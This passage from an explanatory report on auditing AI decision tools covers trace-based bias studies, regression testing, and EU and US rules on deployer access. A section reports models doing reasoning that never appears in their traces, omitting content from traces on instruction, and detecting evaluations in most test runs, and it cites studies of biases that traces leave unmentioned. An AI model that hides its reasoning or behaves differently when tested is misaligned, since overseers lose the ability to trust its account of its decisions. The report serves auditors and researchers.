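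*Biases in the Blind Spot* tested seven models on tasks closer to hiring and lending than exam questions with planted hints: 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. A language model read 30 examples from each set and proposed characteristics that might affect the decision. For each characteristic, it then produced two versions of every application, for instance with different religious affiliations. Where the two versions led to different decisions, the researchers had another model check whether either reasoning trace gave the characteristic as a reason. They reported an unmentioned bias if the changes significantly favoured one version and the characteristic was cited in at most 30% of those cases.

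In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. Religion came up as a reason in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision differed between the two versions of an application. In one case where the decisions differed, the model's reasoning treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. A loan officer who read either trace alone would have seen a normal financial argument.

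The method also found biases that an auditor might not have thought to test. Both Gemma 3 models approved loan applications more often when they were written in a formal tone (by 3.3 and 4.4 points), and QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers for a job whose description did not mention languages.

A mention of race in a trace shows neither that the model is biased nor that it is fair. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race far more often than the other models. For one race-related characteristic, it did so in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it tended to add that such details were irrelevant. The study counts even a denial as a mention, so its list of unmentioned biases excludes any bias that Grok's traces discuss, although that bias may still affect decisions. Grok's traces gave an auditor more to investigate, but its decisions were not necessarily fairer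 than those of the other models.

The individual findings are less certain than the overall pattern. About a third of the reported biases had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The judgments of the model that checked the traces matched those of human judges on 84 of 100 samples. In most of the mismatches, the model flagged mentions where people found none, which would make the list of unmentioned biases too short. In a separate check, the researchers put secret biases into a model's system prompt, and their method detected 34 of 40. This check also matters to buyers of finished products, because it shows that a vendor's prompt can bias decisions without leaving a sign in the trace.

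Training a model to reason at length may not reduce the number of biases it leaves unmentioned. In one comparison on loan decisions, QwQ-32B and a related model without this training had the same number of unmentioned biases, though not the same ones.

Traces are therefore most useful as leads for further testing. If a trace mentions an applicant's age, the deployer should change the age and rerun the application many times, then do the same for many other applicants. It should also test characteristics that no trace mentions. Output-only access is enough for these tests.

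How much of the trace a deployer sees depends on how it gets the model. A deployer that runs an open-weights model on its own machines can save the full text. The provider of a closed model chooses whether to return the full text, a summary or nothing, and makes that choice partly to protect its trade secrets. A summary can leave out a relevant sentence, so a deployer that finds no mention of age can't tell whether the full text had one. The vendor of a finished product may also receive more of the trace than it passes on, and a buyer should ask about this before signing.

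### Reasoning that is never written down

Even a full trace may omit work that the model did without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can do without written working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only those that would take up to about six minutes.

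Nobody has worked out what those minutes mean for hiring or lending decisions. But comparing a CV with a list of requirements takes much less calculation than a 40-minute competition problem, so a model that can solve the problem without writing out its reasoning can probably assess the CV that way too. Its reasoning trace may then be accurate in every line and still have little to do with how it reached the decision.

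The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and the report has no figures on how often models omit things in ordinary use. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) expects the trend to continue. It links better pretraining to more unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning to more control over what the trace contains. The paper describes both measures as imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model.

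This matters for deployers that use software to scan traces for problems. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one AI agent to check another's actions and reasoning text. Such a scan can still catch a false assumption that a model writes down, as in the nurse's case, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

Models can also detect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Hospitals and banks that audit with invented cases should therefore check the results against logged decisions about real ones.

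### Changes behind the same product name

A successful audit applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. The vendor can later switch models, rewrite the system prompt or tighten a filter without changing the product's name or interface. The model company can also update the model without the vendor's involvement.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which thought that several changes had each looked beneficial but did harm in combination. In May 2025, somebody modified the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, which then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Modifying a prompt can change a model's output in this way even if the weights stay the same, so a log that records only the model's version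 would not show the cause.

The public noticed both changes because they were bizarre and affected popular chatbots. A hiring tool that started rejecting 3% more applicants from one group would not attract such attention. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep a change log for each version, with the training data and methods behind the update and any changes to the surrounding code. A less detailed log would still help deployers. A vendor that won't reveal its system prompt could record a hash, a short code computed from the text that almost certainly changes if anyone edits a word. The deployer would then know which day the prompt changed without reading it.

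### A regression test

A deployer can also look for changes itself by running a fixed set of cases before and after an update, which software engineers call a regression test. Suppose the hospital collects 400 past applications for which experienced recruiters have agreed on the right decision. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | New version right | New version wrong |
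|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 310 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 48 |

Accuracy has fallen from 85% (340 of 400) to 80.5% (322 of 400). To judge whether this could be chance, the hospital can use McNemar's test, which *Biases in the Blind Spot* also used for its pairs of applications. The test ignores the 358 cases whose result stayed the same. If the update made the tool neither better nor worse, the other 42 should split about evenly between newly wrong and newly right. With *b* newly wrong cases and *c* newly right ones, the statistic is

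χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 12)² / 42 = 7.7,

which gives a p-value of about 0.005. A split this uneven would therefore be rare if the update had made no overall difference, and the hospital should go back to the old version or call the vendor.

Using the same cases for both versions makes the test much more sensitive. If the hospital had tried them on separate sets of 400 applications and got the same accuracies, the p-value would have been about 0.09, and it might have dismissed the drop as noise.

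The overall result can also hide a shift in errors between groups. Suppose 30 cases become wrong after an update and 30 become right, so accuracy is unchanged and χ² is 0. If 24 of the newly wrong cases but only 6 of the newly right ones come from group B, that group has 18 more errors than before and group A has 18 fewer. Within group B, χ² is (24 − 6)² / 30 = 10.8, with a p-value of about 0.001.

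Small groups are a problem here too. If 40 of the 400 applications come from a minority group, and five decisions on them change from right to wrong while none changes from wrong to right, the group's error rate has risen by 12.5 percentage points. But an exact version of the test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of 0.06. The hospital should therefore include more cases from small groups than their share of applicants would suggest.

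Frequent testing, like comparing many groups, produces false alarms (two or three a year for weekly tests at the 5% level), so the hospital should check any alarm on fresh cases. Because the regular cases are fixed, they can't show whether the applicants have changed. To detect such changes, the hospital needs its logs of real decisions, as at Mount Sinai.

### Checking which model is answering

When a regression test fails, the deployer will want to know which part of the system changed. If the vendor has logged its exact requests, it can resend them directly to the model company's interface. If the new replies match the old ones apart from the usual variation, the change is probably in the vendor's own software, such as the parser or the threshold. Otherwise, the model or its settings have probably changed.

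To detect a model change, the deployer can submit the same borderline application 100 times on each of two dates and compare how often the model recommends an interview. If it does so 70 times in March and 50 times in June, the p-value for the difference is about 0.004, which suggests that something has changed even if each answer looks reasonable on its own. Using several different prompts strengthens the comparison, because two models may agree on one application and differ on the next. Asking the model for its name is less reliable, since a system prompt can dictate the answer.

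A deployer can use the same method to check a vendor's statement that its product runs on a particular open-weight model. The deployer downloads the model, sends the same prompts to it and to the product, and compares the answers. A difference could mean that the statement is false, but it could also come from further training, a hidden system prompt or a compressed copy of the weights. To rule out these other causes, the deployer would need the vendor's prompt, settings and exact version of the weights.

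## What European law entitles a deployer to see

To explain a fault, a deployer often needs logs, prompts or test results that only the vendor holds. The EU's AI Act gives deployers a right to some of this. Providers of high-risk systems must supply written information about how the system performs and how to use it. No article gives a deployer, in that role, a right to the model's weights, activations, source code or training data.

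Most of these rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, credit, education and welfare. The later date applies to AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I and need an independent assessment. A hiring tool belongs to the first group, and a surgical risk score sold as a medical device would probably belong to the second.

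The provider of an Annex III system can also exempt it by deciding that it poses no significant risk, but must then enter the system in an EU database. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine civil society groups, objects that the amendments removed the provider's reasons from the public entry. An employer could therefore learn from the entry that its vendor claims an exemption, but not why.

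### What the provider must write down

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The table, based on Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, lists the parts relevant to errors and bias. The examples are invented.

| Information | When the provider owes it | What the surgical hospital might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, the measure used, and known circumstances that affect it | Always | The score has an AUC of 0.85, but less when blood results are old |
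| Known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Always | Doctors may delay surgery for patients with wrongly high scores |
| Performance for specific groups | "When appropriate" | The score misses more complications in patients over 80 |
| Input specifications, or other relevant information about the training and test data | "When appropriate" | Creatinine must be in micromoles per litre |
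| Features that help to explain an output | "Where applicable" | The screen lists the five inputs that raised the score most |
| Help in interpreting outputs | "Where applicable" | A score of 20 means a 20% risk within 30 days |
| Changes planned at the time of the first assessment | If there are any | The provider will recalibrate the score every year |

The two items that would help most with bias are results by group and information about the data, but the provider has to include them only "when appropriate". The provider writes the instructions, so it is the first to judge what is appropriate. The wording on data also contains an "or", which could let a provider specify the units for each input and leave out where the training patients came from.

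The list does not include the target variable, but a provider can hardly state a score's accuracy without naming what the score predicts. The instructions for the care-management score would therefore probably have shown that it predicted cost.

Providers must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its outputs and override them. If a provider learns that a system breaks the Act's requirements, it must correct or withdraw the system and inform the deployers.

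### Who gets the logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system is working. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies writing the technical standards for the Act, sent out a draft standard for comment in May 2026, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging in more detail.

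Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. An authority can demand the provider's logs if it gives reasons, but a deployer has no such right. Article 13 entitles the deployer only to a description, "where relevant", of how to collect, store and interpret logs. In the example of the nurse whose licence the hiring tool could not find, the vendor held the two log entries that explained the rejection. The hospital would have needed a contract or the vendor's goodwill to get them.

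### What deployers must do with the information

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. They must make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think that normal use puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authority. They must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the existing governance rules in financial law.

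Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 places this duty on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Most private employers are therefore exempt. The duty covers only Annex III systems, so it does not apply to a risk score that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The assessment describes who will be affected, how the system could harm each group, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The deployer then sends the results to the authority on a standard form. The form is still a draft, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

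The Article 27 assessment has to take the provider's instructions into account. If the instructions given to a public employment agency don't include results by group, the agency still has to describe the risks to each group, but Article 27 does not entitle it to ask the provider for more. The agency would have to run its own tests or rely on published research about similar tools.

The amendments let deployers refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. EDRi accepts this where the two assessments overlap, but fears that some deployers will skip the second one. Bias could then be missed, because many data protection assessments concentrate on security, and a target variable that disadvantages one group can cause harm even when every record is secure.

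### What authorities can see

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, can see far more. Article 74 gives them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, if necessary through a remote connection. They can demand source code if they need it to judge whether the system complies and if checks based on the data and documents were not enough. If an authority cannot finish an investigation because a general-purpose model's developer withholds information, it can ask the Commission's AI Office, which must provide whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days.

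A deployer can prompt an investigation by reporting a risk, but these articles do not require the authority to share what it finds. Confidentiality rules protect the provider's trade secrets and source code.

A deployer can gain access of its own only by becoming a provider, as a hospital does when it substantially modifies a high-risk scoring system, for instance. The original provider must then supply the documentation needed to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give "targeted technical access", including for testing. The amendments added this list and made breaches punishable by fines. But the hospital would also take on all of a provider's duties, and the original provider can still invoke its trade secrets. A company that sells a general chat system can avoid the duty to provide this information and access by stating clearly that customers may not turn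 it into a high-risk system.

| | Deployer | Deployer that has become a provider | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No, only the instructions for use | Enough to assess compliance | Full access |
| Training and test data | A description, "when appropriate" | Not mentioned | Full access |
| Logs held by the original provider | No | Not mentioned | On a reasoned request |
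| Special access for testing | No | Yes, "targeted" | Yes |
| Source code | No | Not mentioned | As a last resort |
| Weights | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in Article 74 |

Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies can also request documents through the market surveillance authority, and can ask it to organise tests if the documents are not enough. EDRi criticises this indirect route as slower and weaker. But the amendment also dropped a clause that had limited such requests to Annex III systems, and equality bodies keep any power other laws give them to question companies directly.

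Equality bodies can also act without seeing inside a system. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes how Dutch and French equality bodies found in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory. Their decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness. In France, women made up 93% of the people shown advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those shown advertisements for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta rejected the French decision, arguing that its algorithms simply select the people most likely to be interested.

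### Information along the supply chain

A vendor that builds a recruiting tool on another company's model has rights that its customers lack. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give such vendors enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. Article 25 also requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply.

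The employer is not a party to either arrangement. It receives the vendor's instructions for use, which contain what the vendor learned and chose to pass on. If neither the model's developer nor the vendor tested how the model treats older applicants, that information may be missing from both the developer's documentation and the vendor's instructions.

Developers of open models do not owe the Article 53 documentation if the licence is free and open-source and the weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 25 also exempts free and open-source components from the written agreement, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Formally, a vendor that builds a high-risk tool on a downloaded general-purpose model therefore needs an agreement with the model's developer. Airbnb and DoorDash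 had no such agreement for the Chinese models they used, and it is unclear whether a standard licence would count as one.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Many organisations cannot compare error rates between ethnic groups because they do not hold the data. EU data protection law tightly restricts "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a, which has applied since 27 July 2026, extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

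The processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct a bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination. Six conditions apply:

| Condition | What an employer testing a hiring tool would have to do |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | Consider invented CVs first |
| Technical limits on re-use, and up-to-date security and privacy measures | Replace names with codes and keep ethnicity in a separate file |
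| Strict, documented access for authorised people only | Name the analysts and log each time they open the file |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | Keep the file away from the vendor |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before collecting anything |
| Written reasons why the processing was necessary and other data would not do | Record why invented CVs were not enough |

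An employer would often have a good argument that it meets the first condition, because pairs of invented CVs can show whether a name changes a tool's output, but not how often the tool rejects real applicants who are qualified.

The deletion requirement is harder to combine with regular monitoring. An employer that corrects a bias in March must delete the ethnicity data. If the vendor updates the model in June, the employer may have to collect the data again to check that the bias has not returned.

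Article 4a does not require deployers to look for bias or applicants to state their ethnicity. An employer that never checks for bias may still be liable under discrimination law.

The Commission argued that the change would make it easier to comply with data protection law, according to Council of the EU documents. The final text adds that deployers can cause bias themselves and that bias also occurs in systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that score applications for public permits. The EU's data protection authorities did not oppose the extension outright, but in January 2026 they recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reports.

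EDRi, which is more critical, argues that replacing names with codes gives weak protection because AI tools can often re-identify people. It also argues that regulators will struggle to detect misuse in systems that are not high-risk, since these face few other rules, and fears that sensitive data will become a normal part of AI development. These risks are serious, but without such data an organisation often has to guess people's ethnicity, which carries its own privacy risks and tends to hide real gaps between groups.

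### A joint audit when only one side may see the data

The ban on access by other parties makes a joint audit harder because the employer knows its applicants' ethnicity, while the vendor has the logs and perhaps the model. The simplest audit would combine the ethnicity data and the logs in one table, but an employer relying on Article 4a cannot give the vendor the ethnicity column or let the vendor's engineers look at it.

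The vendor can also send data to the employer. Suppose the vendor suspects that its licence check fails more often for some groups. It sends the employer 2,000 application numbers with the result of each check. The employer matches them to its own file and finds that the check failed for 40 of 1,600 applicants from the majority (2.5%) and 36 of 400 from a minority (9%). It sends back only these four totals, which do not identify anyone, although totals for a minority group of three could reveal something about a particular person.

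This works, but slowly, because the vendor cannot search the failed cases for a pattern by ethnicity, and testing each new idea takes another exchange. The employer needs someone who can do the analysis, and the vendor has to release more of its logs than it might like.

Testing a model's internals raises the same problem. To train a probe that detects ethnicity, an auditor needs activations and ethnicity labels for the same applicants. Either the vendor hands over the activations, or both sides use invented CVs or artificial prompts that contain nobody's personal data, as Karvonen and Marks did.

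The ban also hinders deployers that want to combine their data, as the Boston hospitals did, because each has too few cases from a small group. Under Article 4a, European hospitals in that position could combine their totals but not their patients' records. The text does not define "other parties", so it is unclear whether an outside auditor or cloud company working on a hospital's instructions counts as one. An organisation with another legal basis, such as explicit consent, would follow the rules for that basis instead, though job applicants may not feel free to refuse an employer's request for consent.

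### The draft standard on bias

The Act sets requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. Companies do not have to follow these standards, but if they do, authorities presume that they comply with the requirements the standards cover. The standard for bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment in October 2026.

Napolitano reports that the draft would require providers to identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, providers would choose a fairness measure, justify it and set the largest acceptable error before testing. According to the draft, no system can optimise every measure at once. Providers would have to test the data and the outputs, but testing what happens in real use would only be recommended.

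They would also have to show that a system is acceptable, rather than presume it is until a test proves otherwise. This makes a large difference for small groups. In the Boston sepsis data, a conventional test shows no significant gap between the true positive rates for Black and White patients, so the model passes. If the provider had to show that the gap was below 10 points, the model would fail, because the data are compatible with a gap of 15 points.

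All these choices would go into a "bias profile" in the technical documentation, which authorities can see but deployers cannot. Yet the standard deals with bias that the provider and the deployer do not want, based on their specifications, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*. A hospital can hardly judge whether a provider's tolerance suits its patients without knowing what that tolerance is. The instructions for use may include some of the results, and the hospital can ask for the rest in the contract.

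The drafting has been contentious too. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the standards bodies' role in the Act, describes a dilemma that some commentators see. The bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle questions of value themselves, but they may never reach a consensus if they seek one among groups with opposing interests.

CEN and CENELEC made this harder in October 2025, when they tried to speed up their work by giving delayed drafts to a small drafting group and deciding to skip the final vote on any standard that gets a positive response in the public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from that consultation would then wait for the standard's next version. A hospital that asks in the consultation for access to the bias profile might therefore see no change in the first edition.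 According to the law firm CMS, supporters think the plan balances urgency with transparency, while critics say it weakens the principle of consensus. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called in November 2026 for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

### The postponement

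The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amendments delayed them by 16 months. They also delayed the rules for Annex I products by a year. EU lawmakers argued that late standards, and countries that had not set up their authorities in time, would make compliance much more expensive. EDRi replies that guidance and better-funded authorities would have solved the problem without leaving people unprotected for longer.

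The lawmakers were right that the standards were late. Napolitano notes that the first one, on quality management, became official only on 14 October 2026, more than two months after the original deadline. But this is a better reason to delay the rules on testing than to delay Article 13, because a provider does not need a European standard to tell a hospital what its score predicts or to share the group-level results it already has.

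Some deployers will wait much longer, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. If a provider first sells a surgical risk score in July 2028, a private hospital that buys the unchanged product in 2031 will have no right to the Article 13 information. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. EDRi warns that the exemption gives providers a reason to rush products out before the deadline, though many AI products change so often that they may not stay exempt for long.

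By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws that protect people at least as well can apply instead of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 13. Until then, hospitals buying AI medical devices will not know for certain which rules determine what they can see.

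## What American rules ask of banks, hospitals and employers

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, so what a deployer can demand from a vendor depends on its industry and sometimes on its state. In early December 2026, the position is roughly this:

| Deployer | Must it test the tool? | Must the vendor tell it anything? | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with a credit score | Federal guidance recommends it | No | Nothing for ignoring the guidance alone, but regulators can act on unsafe practices and broken laws |
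| Hospital with a risk score in its record system | It must make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | Yes, until 28 December 2026 | The vendor can lose its federal certification |
| Employer in New York City | Yes, through an independent audit every year | No | The city can fine the employer |
| Any of the three in Colorado, from January 2027 | No | Developers have documentation duties | The state can seek up to $20,000 per violation |
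| Larger private employer in California | It must assess privacy risks | Yes, the available facts that the assessment requires | The state can fine either company |

### Banks

From 2011, American banks checked their models against a guidance letter called SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Both texts cover models that a bank buys as well as those it builds, but they differ on what to expect from a vendor:

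| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Banks should require the vendor to explain the product's components, design and intended use | Sound practice includes understanding the model's design and conceptual soundness |
| Training data | Banks should obtain information about the data and judge whether they resemble the bank's own | Sound practice includes understanding the development data |
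| Test results and limits | Vendors should provide test results and state where the product may be unreliable | Sound practice includes understanding the model's performance |
| Monitoring | Vendors should monitor the product and tell clients the results, and the bank should check its own outcomes | The bank should check its own outcomes |
| Loss of the vendor | Banks should plan for it and keep as much knowledge in-house as they can | Not mentioned |

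Under the old text, a bank could tell a vendor that regulators expected vendors to hand over design documents and test results. Under SR 26-2, regulators still expect the bank to have this knowledge but no longer say that the vendor should supply it. They also accept that a bank may not receive the code, data or method because these are proprietary. IBM calls the two texts "directionally consistent" on vendor models but different in depth. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new expectations for validating such models as streamlined.

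SR 11-7 also advised banks whose vendors might withhold code to rely more on benchmarking against other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input and seeing how the score changes. With the invented credit formula discussed earlier, changing only the postcode default rate would show that each percentage point lowers the score by 10 points, and four well-chosen queries would reveal the whole formula. But no number of queries would show which borrowers the vendor had trained the model on or what it had counted as a default, so the bank would need the vendor's cooperation to find out.

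A bank that gets no answers faces no penalty under the guidance itself. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and departing from it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 under which examiners do not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. A footnote in SR 26-2 adds that regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

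The guidance is also narrow in scope. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks presumably buy more of their models and have fewer people to check them. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). A bank therefore has federal advice on validating a logistic regression but not a language model that reads mortgage applications, like the one Tripathy and Buckmann tested. For such systems, SR 26-2 says only that a bank's own risk practices should guide its controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin says that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

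SR 26-2 leaves a further gap on bias, because it defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and does not mention discrimination. A credit model that rejects good borrowers from one group may cost the bank very little, so a validation that follows the guidance closely could still miss the problem. The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring whose appendix covered legal compliance as well as financial soundness.

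Discrimination in lending falls under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act instead. The Act also gives banks a practical reason to insist on some access, because a lender that turns someone down must be able to give the specific main reasons. Lenders couldn't comply if vendors sold them only a score, so credit scores usually come with reason codes. The code for the applicant above would point to the postcode. But these codes explain one decision at a time, so they don't show whether the model treats one group worse.

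### Hospitals

Hospitals have had a stronger right to information than banks, but they are about to lose it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified systems, which they need for some Medicare programmes. In January 2024, ONC published a rule, HTI-1, that required certified systems to show users facts called "source attributes" about each predictive tool that the system's developer supplied. The deadline was 31 December 2024, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

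There are 31 attributes, in nine groups:

| Group | Number | What a hospital can read |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool and who paid for it, what value it produces, and whether that is a prediction, a recommendation or something else |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Unsuitable tasks, settings and patients, and known risks and limits |
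| Development | 4 | Who was in the training data, how well they represent patients and fit the intended setting, and whether inputs include race, sex, age and similar facts |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and to reduce bias |
| Outside validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on other data, where, on which patients and how |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on the developer's data and on other data, and studies of the tool's effect on patients |
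| Monitoring | 4 | How anyone tracks accuracy and fairness over time, and the results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

This list is stricter on bias than Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires providers to give results for specific groups only "when appropriate". It can also expose a bad target variable, like the cost target in the care-management score, because developers must describe the output.

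However, the rule requires developers to disclose tests, not to run all of them. They can mark outside validation and local results as unavailable, but not fairness on their own test data. They must also say whether the tool uses race, sex and a few similar inputs, but they don't have to list every input. A card for Epic's first sepsis model could therefore have left out antibiotic orders, one of the model's inputs.

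In December 2025, ONC proposed a further rule, HTI-5, to cut back the certification programme. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* page says the proposal would "fully remove" the requirements for these cards, which ONC calls AI model cards. When ONC finalised the rule in October 2026, it cut 14 of the programme's 60 criteria instead of the proposed 34. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule still removed the cards and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* review confirms that the government published the rule on 28 October and that it takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few parts that start on 1 January. Until the rule takes effect, a hospital can save copies of the cards for the tools it uses.

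According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC justified the removal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that producing them discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards were mainly useful to the staff who buy, approve and monitor AI tools. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label.

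The commenters have the better argument. A doctor on a night shift has no time to read about training data, but the committee that decides whether to turn on a tool does, and it needs that information before any doctor sees a score. Nonalgorithmic adds that many tools inside record systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so only the discrimination rule covers them.

That rule, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies to hospitals that receive federal funds. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The simplest way to identify them is to check the card. Once the cards are gone, hospitals will still have this duty but will have to ask each vendor for the information, and vendors will be able to refuse unless their contracts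 require disclosure. Proxies for these attributes will be even harder to find.

Medicare's own use of AI shows what a deployer can learn if it has the power to demand records. In a pilot called WISeR, companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in six states, and they earn part of the savings from denials. Nonalgorithmic reports that Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months, over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. Its account is based on government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit.

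In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The software may have been right to leave some of those to a human, so this share is not the AI's error rate. But anyone running the programme could use it to choose which cases to examine first, and could calculate it from just a record of the AI's answers and the final decisions.

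### Employers in New York City

Federal law does not require employers to test hiring tools or vendors to disclose anything about them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

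The auditor's calculations don't require the model's weights or training data. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the group selected most often. If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

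Although the duty falls on the employer, the vendor often arranges the audit. It pools the records of several customers, pays an auditor and gives each customer the summary. The city's rules let an employer rely on pooled records if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool before. This is cheaper and gives the auditor more cases, but it can hide problems at one employer. Here is an invented example:

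| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers together | 2,400 of 12,000 (20%) | 1,440 of 8,000 (18%) | 0.90 |
| One employer among them | 75 of 300 (25%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.60 |

The employer could comply with the law by publishing the ratio of 0.90, even if its own ratio is well below the 0.80 set by the four-fifths rule. The cause might be the threshold it chose or the mix of jobs it advertises. The employer can find this out from its own records without the vendor's help, but the law does not require it to check.

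Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, though the figure could become evidence in a discrimination case. The required audit does not cover age or disability. Because it compares only selection rates, it also can't show whether the tool rejects a larger share of qualified people in one group than in another.

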